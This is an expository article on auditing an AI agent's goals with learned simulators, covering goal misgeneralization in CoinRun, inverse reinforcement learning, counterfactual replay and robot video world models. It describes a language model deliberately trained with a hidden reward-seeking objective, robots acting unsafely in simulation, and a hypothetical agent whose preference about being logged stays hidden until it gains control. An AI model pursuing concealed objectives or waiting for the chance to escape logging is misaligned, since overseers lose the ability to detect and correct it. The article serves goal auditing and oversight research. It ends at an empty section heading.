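# Auditing an AI agent's goals with learned simulators

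## What a goal audit looks for and where a learned simulator comes in

A goal audit is an investigation of which goal an AI agent pursues, rather than how well it performs. One way to do this is to train a model of the agent's surroundings, let the agent act inside that model, and see what it heads for. The idea draws on work about robots, game-playing programs and language models. These fields use overlapping vocabularies, so a few terms need defining first.

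An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes and acts, such as a robot arm with a camera, a program playing a video game, or a language model that reads files and runs commands. An *observation* is what the agent receives at a given step. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, and in most current agents a neural network computes that rule. The intermediate quantities the network produces along the way (activations, the contents of a memory, sometimes an explicit plan) make up the agent's *internal state*. A *rollout* is the episode that results when the agent acts step by step in a real or simulated environment.

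Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The environment returns a *reward*, a number that scores what the agent did, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to collect more of it. The agent's *goal* is what its behaviour is directed at across situations, and it may differ from the reward. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* uses the term "alignment audit" for an investigation into whether a language model pursues an objective its developers don't know about.

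### CoinRun: one behaviour, two goals

The best-known demonstration that good performance can conceal the wrong goal comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game whose levels are generated by a program. The agent starts at the left, sees only the pixels on the screen, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only reaching the coin earns points, and it earns 10. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent was good at reaching the coin.

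The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable place in each level. The agent dodges and jumps as competently as before, but it "generally ignores the coin completely" and runs to the right-hand end.

It is hard to measure how often the agent ignores the coin, because an agent running right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) re-ran the experiment and scored it somewhat differently in *CoinRun*, a paper promoting their company's own remedy. Their standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a baseline that always moves right and chooses at random whether to jump picked it up in 55.50%. The gap of 3.63 points may reflect only skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Overall, it missed the coin in about 41% of levels, and many of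 its successes are weak evidence that it wanted the coin.

The training levels could not have determined whether the agent learned to seek the coin or the right-hand end. Let *R* be a reward for reaching the coin and *R′* a reward for reaching the right-hand end. On every training level, the agent would earn *R* and *R′* at the same moment, so a policy that is best for one is best for the other, and more levels of the same type would not separate them. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some solutions before others, led it to run right, which was apparently easier to learn.

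Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: in a new environment the agent earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. An agent that gets stuck or falls into a pit has a capability failure instead. To distinguish the two, they compare two explanations of a recorded path. In the first, a reward-seeking agent produced the path, and the calculation averages over the rewards it might be seeking. In the second, the path came from a "device", a policy that reacts to its inputs without aiming at anything. Goal misgeneralization means that test reward is low but the first explanation gives the path higher probability. In a small gridworld, the calculation worked as intended. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths leading to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 to paths from a policy that could no longer navigate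 well. Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice auditors judge competence by eye or by simpler measures.

Moving the coin ruled out one goal but left several possible, including running right and seeking the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, which favours "move right". The agent also has a *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates suggested the wall was the goal, because they peaked just before the wall and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An auditor who had looked only at the critic would have named the wrong goal. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also looked inside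 a CoinRun agent and concluded that its internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all.

Other cases suggest that the revealing change can be hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where it earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training. When the researchers reversed only this ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Current models show a similar pattern in their decision rules. In *Choosing What to Observe*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five vision-language models a form on which one field says which of two price tables holds the answer. With two looks left, a planner behaves identically to a policy that always reads that field first. With one look left, a planner goes straight to a table, but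 the models made this optimal switch 0 times out of 40.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels that separate the true goal from a proxy "distinguishing levels". Developers who know what to vary may need only a few of them. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. An auditor usually arrives after training and has to find a distinguishing situation without knowing which feature the developers forgot to vary.

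### The audit loop

Langosco and colleagues could move the coin because they had the game's source code. Suppose that the code were lost and only recordings of play remained. An auditor could then train a *learned simulator*, also called a world model, on the recordings. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write such a model as a probability distribution

*p*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

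where *o* is the observation, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *s* a compact summary of the situation, which the model infers from the history of observations and actions. For a goal audit the indispensable output is the next observation, since that is what the agent will respond to.

The auditor first records the agent's observations and actions at every step, along with its internal state if the auditor can access it, and then trains the simulator on these records. Next, the auditor chooses something to change, here the position of the coin, to create a *counterfactual episode*. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets a strict standard for this step, which is to replay the same world and alter only the thing under study. Otherwise, two simulated episodes can both look plausible but differ in some hidden background factor, which makes it unclear what caused a difference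 in the agent's behaviour.

Next the agent runs in the simulator. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes this cycle for robots. The simulator takes the policy's action and predicts the next camera frames, the policy uses those frames to pick another action, and the cycle repeats. Because each new action depends on predicted frames, an early error can make the whole episode diverge from what would have happened in reality.

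Results are easiest to interpret if the auditor has written down beforehand how the agent would behave under each candidate goal. For example, an agent would turn back for a coin it had passed if its goal was to get coins, but not if its goal was to run right. Dithering supports neither goal, and may only mean that the agent is confused by an odd image. Finally, the auditor checks the finding outside the simulator by staging the same situation in reality or in a trusted coded simulation.

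If the recordings in this example come only from training levels, they never show a coin in the middle of a level. The simulator then has to extrapolate how such a scene looks and what happens when the agent touches the coin. In many real audits too, the simulator would have the least evidence about the situations the auditor most wants to understand.

### Why use a learned simulator at all

When a video game's code is available, editing the levels by hand is simpler and more trustworthy than using a learned simulator. The reason to use one is to audit agents in environments that nobody can edit or rerun as freely.

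The plainest reason to use a simulator is danger. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, notes that many of the most serious risks from robots cannot be tested directly, because a failed test may cause property damage, injury or death. Some of these outcomes are also irreversible. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested for unsafe behaviour in simulation first. Its researchers edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and used a video model to predict what would follow. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it moved its gripper to the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still inside. The researchers then staged the scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviours. These tests examined behaviour and do not establish the robot's goal, since a robot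 that touches a hand while reaching for a block may have exactly the goal its developers intended but a poor understanding of what is in the way.

Real trials are also slow. Each one needs manual work, and *RoboWorld* (2026) lists hardware, safety, human oversight and physical access to the test site as constraints. It also gives a reason to prefer a learned simulator to a reconstructed one, which is that turning a real scene into a conventional simulation still requires access to the scene and a separate building stage before testing. Some situations are impossible to stage, or at least to stage convincingly, and the Gemini study acknowledges that props are never fully representative.

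None of this makes simulated evidence reliable. *Safety in Embodied AI* also warns that safety guarantees from virtual tests often don't hold once a system leaves the lab.

### What the auditor needs access to

An auditor who has only logs can train a simulator but has no agent to run in it. An imitator trained on the recorded actions could stand in for the agent, but it would give only weak evidence of the agent's goal. CoinRun's original levels don't distinguish seeking the coin from running right, so an imitator trained on them might learn to seek the coin even if the real agent had learned to run right. Its counterfactual rollouts would then reveal the imitator's goal rather than the agent's.

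Being able to run the agent removes that problem, even if the auditor can't inspect its internals. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI use this kind of access in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take anonymized conversations from an earlier model's deployment, keep the opening of each one, and have the candidate model generate a new next response. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a preview of how a candidate model may behave in use. The method estimates how often undesired behaviour will occur, rather than what goals the model has.

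An auditor with access to an agent's internals can record and compare what the agent computes as well as what it does. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) assumes access to recorded steps, the policy itself, and the computation behind every action. Outside a laboratory, usually only the developer has all of this.

Access to the agent's training data can also help auditors. Anthropic secretly trained a language model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from the models that rated it, then gave it to four teams of auditors. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth team failed, and it was the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic cautions against reading much into a comparison of four teams. Its model was also unusually vulnerable to an audit of its data, because a small part of that data explained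 nearly everything about the objective.

### How much of the method exists

No published system appears to model an agent's observations and internal states together to audit its goals, so the evidence for the method comes from its individual parts, which researchers mostly built for other purposes.

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) is the closest early precedent for the whole loop of recording, generating, interpreting and checking. The researchers recorded frames from an agent at work and trained a generator to produce new ones, penalizing it whenever the agent responded differently to a reconstructed frame than to the original. They applied this to a driving agent that had trained only among careful pedestrians, and searched for scenes in which the agent predicted a bad outcome. The generated scenes featured cars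 and traffic lights, but none showed an imminent collision with a person. The researchers suspected that the agent did not register pedestrians as a danger, so they put it in a coded simulation with distracted pedestrians, and it ran them over. However, the generator produced isolated situations rather than rollouts, and the search was for weaknesses, which may not reveal an agent's goal, since a driver that overlooks pedestrians could have any number of goals.

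Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, used the agent's internal representation to generate altered game frames that would make it choose a different action. After seeing such frames, 90% of 30 participants could tell a normal Space Invaders agent from a flawed one that could not see its own ship, up from 57%. These too were single frames. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found few methods for generating counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents.

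Attempts to model internal states have been narrower still. *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents* (2023) counts how often each pair of observation and internal state follows another, but the result is a diagram for people to read. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a generative model on a language model's activations, one token and one layer at a time, with no environment. The phrase "counterfactual auditing" can also mislead, because in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) it means testing whether the simulator responds correctly to changed actions.

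Chung and colleagues come closest to having both halves. They ran agents inside a learned simulator, separately read the agents' internal states, and compared how well each method predicted the next five moves in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Testing prediction is useful, but even perfect predictions may not reveal an agent's goal. On CoinRun's training levels, for example, an observer could have predicted the agent's every jump without learning whether it was after the coin.

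## What counterfactual episodes can reveal about a goal

Since the late 1990s, researchers have studied how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, a problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*. They start with a policy and a description of the environment, and look for a reward under which the policy would do well. In a goal audit, that reward is a candidate description of the agent's goal.

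### Why one environment leaves many rewards possible

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the ambiguity to three causes. First, a reward that is the same in every state is consistent with any behaviour, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Second, rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves behaviour unchanged. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can remove these two ambiguities, and Amin and Singh regard them as mostly superficial. An auditor should worry about the third cause, which is that two rewards can favour the same policy in the observed environment but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

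Their example is a walled grid in which the agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Rebuilding the walls shows which explanation is right. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, it must value *y*, and the distances also indicate how much.

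The set of rewards that fit a policy has an exact description, due to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. A policy π is optimal for a reward *R* if and only if, for every action *a*,

(*P*_π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *R* lists the reward of each state, *P*_π and *P*ₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*, *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Each row requires the policy's choice in one state to be worth at least as much as the alternative. Because the requirements are linear, the rewards that satisfy them form a region with flat sides. Observing the same agent in a second environment gives a second region, and only rewards in both regions remain possible. In CoinRun, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end both remain possible after every training level.

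### What varied environments add

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the environment's dynamics freely needs few environments. To compare two states, the experimenter makes one action keep the agent in the first state and another move it to the second, so the agent's choice shows which state it prefers. One environment can test up to *d*/2 pairs, where *d* is the number of states. A knockout tournament therefore finds the best state in about log *d* environments, and a similar tournament finds the worst.

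In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter repeatedly halves the range of possible α to find the α at which the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value on a scale from worst to best. This search can run for all the states at once. Unless the reward is constant, the procedure recovers it to within ε, apart from its units, in a number of environments proportional to log(*d*/ε).

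Even if a learned simulator gives an auditor this freedom, the theorem also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in each new environment and that the experimenter sees its complete policy, including what it would do in states it never visits. A trained network with fixed weights can adapt to a new environment only as far as its training taught it to. If the auditor secretly swaps the effects of two buttons, the agent's next moves will mostly reflect what it learned before the swap. Auditors can therefore infer goals more safely from visible changes of a kind the agent has learned to handle than from arbitrary changes to the dynamics.

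Restricting the choice of environments reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. Amin and Singh tested 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The experimenter could only place walls. Even the best result from a single maze was off by more than 5 on its worst square, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a set of environments is enough to recover a reward up to a constant. Their agents maximize reward plus a bonus for varying their choices, so their action probabilities reflect how strong their preferences are. With one environment, an observer can pick any long-run value for every state and still find a reward that explains the policy, which leaves as many free numbers as there are states.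 Two environments with |*S*| states each have 2|*S*| such values between them. Because the same reward must explain both agents' policies, comparing the policies gives linear equations linking these values. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of those equations has rank 2|*S*| − 1, one less than the number of values.

The condition is often easy to meet. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. In a 100-square grid, changing the share of moves on which the agent slipped in a random direction from 40% to 20% was enough. But the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, so an auditor who estimated them from data could pass the test by accident. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that widens with the estimation error.

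If some part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, the reward cannot be identified even up to a constant, no matter how many agents are observed. For example, an agent that enjoys sunshine but cannot affect it behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to sunshine. Likewise, an AI agent might have a preference about whether its actions are logged but no means of controlling the logging. That preference would be harmless and would not show in the agent's behavior until it gained that control.

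An auditor may not need to recover the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which every reward that fits the observed environments leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new one. In a grid with wind that the agent could not influence, the reward stayed ambiguous, but observing agents under four wind patterns was enough to work out the optimal policy under others. Restricting the candidate rewards also helps. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the equations had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, including sales and capital stock, they could recover it exactly.

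These conditions are for judging environments that someone has already selected. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select each new environment by looking for the one where a policy based on the current reward estimate would do worst. One of their mazes has three goal squares, and the expert walks to the nearest. Watching the expert repeatedly in the same maze would only ever reveal one goal, while three well-chosen mazes revealed all three, along with most of the lava squares that the expert avoids. The Bayesian version of their method allows for mistakes by assuming that the expert takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. A parameter sets how reliably the expert picks the best action. A model like this turns a proposed goal into probabilities for what the agent will do,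 which an auditor needs to weigh one goal against another.

### The coin example in numbers

Suppose the simulator is perfect, and an auditor considers two goals equally likely, "reach the coin" and "reach the right wall". The auditor moves the coin to the left of the agent's starting point. The agent occasionally makes mistakes, so it would go right with probability 0.1 if its goal were the coin and 0.9 if its goal were the wall. It goes right in all five runs.

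The probability of that result is 0.9⁵ = 0.59049 under the wall goal and 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 under the coin goal. Each run multiplies the odds by 9, so five runs favour the wall goal by 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. If one of the five runs had gone left, the odds would still be 9³, or 729 to 1. On the original training levels, each run would leave the odds unchanged.

This multiplication is valid only if the runs are independent. A deterministic policy restarted five times from identical frames will do the same thing each time, so the auditor still has only the 9 to 1 from a single run. Varying the terrain and the enemies between runs avoids this.

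The odds also compare only the goals on the auditor's list. An agent that simply moves right would be just as likely to produce the same five runs, so the runs cannot distinguish that goal from seeking the wall.

### Replaying an episode that really happened

The five coin runs are fresh rollouts, in which the auditor sets up a situation and lets chance take its course. They show what the agent tends to do. A stricter kind of counterfactual concerns one recorded episode: given everything that happened, including the chance events, what would have happened if one thing had been different? Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe the first kind of question as forward-looking and the second as retrospective. To answer the second, the auditor infers from the record which chance events must have occurred, changes the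 one thing, and replays the episode with the same chance events.

A goal is a tendency across situations, so fresh rollouts usually test it more directly than strict counterfactuals do. Strict counterfactuals matter for questions about a particular incident, such as whether an agent would still have deleted a file if its instructions had been worded differently. They can also make comparisons more precise, because both versions of the episode have the same chance events.

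The difficulty is that a record shows what chance produced but not how. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities depend on the action:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Outcome 2 occurred, and we want to know what the alternative action would have led to. We can model each action as a ruler from 0 to 1, divided into segments whose lengths are the probabilities of its outcomes. A random number between 0 and 1 determines the outcome, and the same number applies whichever action is taken. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have fallen between 0.25 and 0.5, a range that belongs to outcome 3 on the alternative's ruler. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the number fell in the same range,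 but that range belongs to outcome 4 on the alternative's ruler. Both orders give exactly the same probabilities for every action, so no amount of data, even from experiments, can distinguish them.

Oberst and Sontag consider the first ruler's result unreasonable, because the alternative action made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. They therefore add an assumption, *counterfactual stability*, which permits a switch from the observed outcome to another only if the alternative action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's.

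The Gumbel-max construction satisfies this condition. For each outcome *j*, it draws a random number *u*ⱼ between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise *g*ⱼ = −log(−log *u*ⱼ). It then selects the outcome with the highest log *p*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ, so each outcome is selected with probability exactly *p*ⱼ. For a strict counterfactual, it samples noise values that would have produced the observed outcome, keeps them fixed, substitutes the alternative's probabilities and selects the highest value again. In the example above, this gives a third answer from the same table, with outcome 2 happening again about 77% of the time and outcome 4 replacing it in the remaining 23%.

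The choice of Gumbel noise is debatable. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that the noise must be Gumbel under a classic model from choice theory, in which each option has a score plus independent noise and the option with the highest total is chosen. But *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a three-state example in which the observed event carries no information about which of two other states was more likely, yet the Gumbel construction shifts probability from one to the other.

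An alternative is to calculate the range of answers that the data allow. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates ranges that account for both the unknown mechanism and the error in probabilities estimated from recordings. In one gridworld, where a policy's true average return was 333, the bounds averaged 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded paths and 241 to 389 with a million. Even if the transition probabilities were known exactly, the range would be 249 to 387, so most of the uncertainty comes from the mechanism and more data will not remove it. These ranges depend on counterfactual stability and a further assumption of the same type. Without these assumptions, the bounds on a probability often run from 0 to 1.

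Assuming Gumbel-max can lead to poor choices if the assumption is wrong. Lally and colleagues used each method to choose improved actions for recorded episodes of Frozen Lake, a small navigation puzzle, and scored the choices under the least favourable mechanism. Choices based on the bounds averaged 34.6, close to the 34.7 possible with exact probabilities, while choices based on Gumbel-max averaged −4.8.

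If the agent is a program whose random numbers the auditor can save, the auditor only has to infer the environment's chance events. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) tests this approach on a language-model agent that configures a mobile network. The researchers store the Gumbel noise used to sample the agent's words, so they can replay the agent's side of the episode exactly under a reworded instruction. They infer the mobile network's chance events from the record, using a neural network and a simplified simulator. The "real" network was an emulator, so they could find the true outcome by rerunning it with the same random seed. Over 100 test cases, the replay's mean error in predicting data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the emulated real network and 0.33 for a fresh run of the simulator. The researchers weren't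 trying to infer the agent's goal, but the result suggests that keeping chance events the same can improve predictions more than using a more realistic environment.

A replay still reproduces the simulator's errors. Oberst and Sontag built a simulated hospital ward for sepsis, trained a treatment policy on 1,000 recorded patients, and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the learned model. The new policy scored higher than the existing one in standard evaluations, although it was worse, and the counterfactual replays overestimated it just as much. But each replay corresponded to a particular patient, so it could be checked against that patient's chart. For 10% of the patients, a recorded death became a recovery or another better outcome in the replay. One such patient's full chart showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

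### When the agent does not fit the assumptions

So far we have assumed that the agent is reasonably competent, well informed and pursuing some goal. Any of these assumptions can be false, and the coin example shows how much depends on them.

This inference depends on an assumption about the agent's competence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent that wants coins cannot recognize one outside its usual place, in which case it goes right with probability 0.9, as a wall-seeker would. Five rightward runs then have a probability of about 0.118 under the coin goal, instead of 0.00001. The odds in favour of the wall fall from 59,049 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and more runs of the same type cannot raise them above that. The auditor would do better to test the assumption directly, for example by checking whether the agent's actions or internal state respond to a displaced coin at all.

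False beliefs are harder to separate from goals. The agent in CoinRun might run right because it expects another coin there. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how goals, world models and policies are related. A goal and a world model determine a policy, and an observer can infer the goal from a policy and a world model. The paper proves that, for agents capable of many multi-step goals, an observer can also infer the world model from a policy and its goals. An auditor who has only the policy knows neither the goal nor the world model. The proof's method is to give the agent many goals and infer its beliefs from which ones it considers easier, so it applies to agents that accept instructions and pursue them competently. In CoinRun, the auditor could instead let the agent see that the right-hand end is empty. An agent that had wrongly expected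 a coin there should then turn back, if it knows how.

An agent may also have no stable goal. It could have learned one habit for open ground and another for ledges, with no goal that both serve. Inverse reinforcement learning will still return a reward, because it assumes one exists. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks do not correspond to maximizing any reward, and exclude such tasks by assumption. If Amin and Singh's regions from several environments overlap only in constant rewards, no meaningful reward makes the agent optimal in all of those environments. The agent then either lacks a single goal of the assumed form or pursues one imperfectly, and the auditor needs other evidence to tell which. The auditor can also infer a goal from some of the episodes and test whether it predicts the agent's choices in the rest.

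### How far records can predict new behaviour

Records of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment, even if the agent is ideal and has accurate beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who has watched an agent in one environment and wants to predict its decisions in another without running it there. The paper assumes that the agent maximizes its expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to an internal model of the world. It also assumes that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the original environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their circumstances and the resulting utility. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision in the new environment, and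 *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

Suppose that someone intervenes to fix a variable *Z* at the value *z*. When utility *Y* is either 0 or 1 and the agent has no other information before deciding, their main theorem reduces to a short test. The observer can rule out a decision *d*\* if and only if some alternative *d* satisfies

*P*_d(*Z* = *z*, *Y* = 1) + *P*_d\*(*Z* = *z*, *Y* = 0) > 1.

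The left-hand side is the sum of two frequencies. The first is how often *z* arose by itself and *d* succeeded, among cases where the agent chose *d*. The second is how often *z* arose and *d*\* failed, among cases where it chose *d*\*. Neither can exceed the frequency of *z*, so if *z* occurred in half of the cases or fewer, the observer can rule out nothing, whatever the results were. The full theorem allows the agent to see other information first, but its bound is just as uninformative when *z* is very rare. The extreme case is a *z* that never occurred in training, such as a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level.

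Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. A blood-pressure variable equals 1 in 40% of patients. Among those patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI will then treat people who also take a drug that sets the variable to 1 for everyone. The records don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment with their blood pressure altered. As far as the observer can tell, the AI may believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. With the same success rates, the variable would have to equal 1 in more than two thirds of patients before the observer could rule out treatment 0.

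Relaxing the assumptions widens this range. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, it might consider treatment 1 worse by 0.55. An agent that ignores small differences in utility is also harder to predict, because the test must then clear a higher threshold. The most relevant relaxation for a goal audit is that the agent may pursue a proxy instead of the utility the observer measures. If the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good, the AI might consider treatment 1 worse by up to 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured utility, which is what the auditor is trying to find out, the records impose no constraint.

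This is a strong reason to run the agent instead of extrapolating from its logs. In a rollout with the coin moved, the auditor can observe the agent's decision rather than deduce it. The limits still apply to every situation the auditor did not simulate. Bellot and colleagues prove that evidence from several environments tightens the bounds if the agent understands the effects of its decisions in each of them, so a set of varied episodes can support predictions that a single environment cannot. They also prove that if an agent learns only that part of its environment has changed, but not how, the observer cannot exclude any decision. An audit therefore has to specify what might differ in deployment, such as where the coin will be, before its episodes can support a prediction about what the agent will do there.

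## Simulating images and physical scenes

Most agents that researchers have run inside learned simulators are robots with cameras. Their policies are usually *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. If a cup falls over in the simulation, the simulator has to produce an image of the fallen cup, as seen by the cameras the policy trained with, because the policy can't use a text description of the event.

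That requirement excludes some very capable world models. MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman performance in several domains, learned a model that predicts only what its planner uses, as Zidan and colleagues explain in their survey, so an outside agent placed in that model would receive no observations. Images also include details that nobody thought to list. If a robot has learned to respond to the colour of the tablecloth, an auditor can discover this only in a simulator that shows tablecloths.

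A robot policy often needs more input than a single camera image. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for policies that expect images from a camera on the robot's wrist as well as views of the whole workspace. Earlier simulators generated a single outside view, in which an object would sometimes snap into the gripper without any contact. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the robot's readings of its own joint positions. Without these readings, a policy may receive its last command in place of a measurement, and then it cannot detect whether the arm reached the commanded position.

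### How the simulator learns and runs

A simulator of this kind has three parts. An *encoder* compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, its *latent*. A predictor takes the latents of past frames and the agent's actions, and produces latents for the next frames. A *decoder* turns the predicted latents back into images.

Ha and Schmidhuber built an influential early version in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). Their encoder and decoder formed an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. Their predictor was a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. It output a probability distribution over the next latent, because many environments are partly random. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that the encoder processed each frame in isolation, so any memory of objects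 that had gone out of view had to be stored in the recurrent network.

The robot simulators discussed below replace the recurrent network with a video *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from frames. Ctrl-World is a typical case. Guo and colleagues started from a public video generator with 1.5 billion parameters, which could animate a scene but took no robot actions as input. They trained it further on 95,599 recorded episodes of a robot arm in 564 scenes, about 19,000 of them failures. In each training step, they took the true next frames *x*₀ and mixed them with random noise ε:

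*x*_τ = √ᾱ_τ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_τ) · ε.

The number ᾱ_τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the clean frames *x*₀ remains at noise level τ. The network takes the noisy frames, some earlier frames and the actions, and outputs an estimate *x̂*₀ of the clean frames. Training minimizes the squared error ‖*x̂*₀ − *x*₀‖². At high noise levels, the network has to rely on the earlier frames and the actions to predict what happens next. To generate new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps.

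The trained simulator and the policy then take turns:

1. The auditor supplies a first frame and an instruction.
2. The policy returns a short block of actions. Ctrl-World handles up to 15 at a time, which cover one second.
3. The simulator converts the actions into positions of the arm. It consults seven earlier frames, spaced one to two seconds apart, and generates the next second of video for all three cameras.
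4. The last generated frames go back to the policy, which returns its next block of actions.

Twenty rounds give an episode of about 20 seconds. Only the first frame has to come from a real camera, and the auditor can edit that frame.

A simulator can accept an agent's actions and make almost no use of them, depending on how the actions enter the network. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs by scoring how closely the simulated arm followed its reference path. A video model that received no actions scored 0.158. Feeding the actions in through cross-attention, a standard way of connecting text to images, raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the commanded movement as an image-like map and stacking it on the noisy frames raised it to 0.353. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses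 the term "counterfactual collapse" for a related failure, in which a model predicts plausible futures but doesn't distinguish between actions with different consequences.

Since 2018, learned simulators have improved mainly by covering a wider range of scenes. Ha and Schmidhuber's model learned about one environment from recordings of it, while a current video model has been trained on footage of a large share of the things an auditor might want to put on a table. *PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still uses an encoder, a predictor and a decoder, but its predictor combines a language model, which writes a timed description of what will happen, with a 29-billion-parameter diffusion model that generates the video. The first stage of training alone used about 700 million clips.

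Long episodes are still hard to simulate. When Chen and colleagues gave PAN 2 plans with several steps, it simulated 75.1% of the steps correctly but only 34.0% of the plans from start to finish. That was the best result among the six models compared, and the worst simulated 4.0% of plans correctly. If each step has a 75% chance of being right, four independent steps would all be right only 32% of the time. An auditor can't use an episode as evidence past the first wrong step that the agent responds to.

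### Google DeepMind's Veo study

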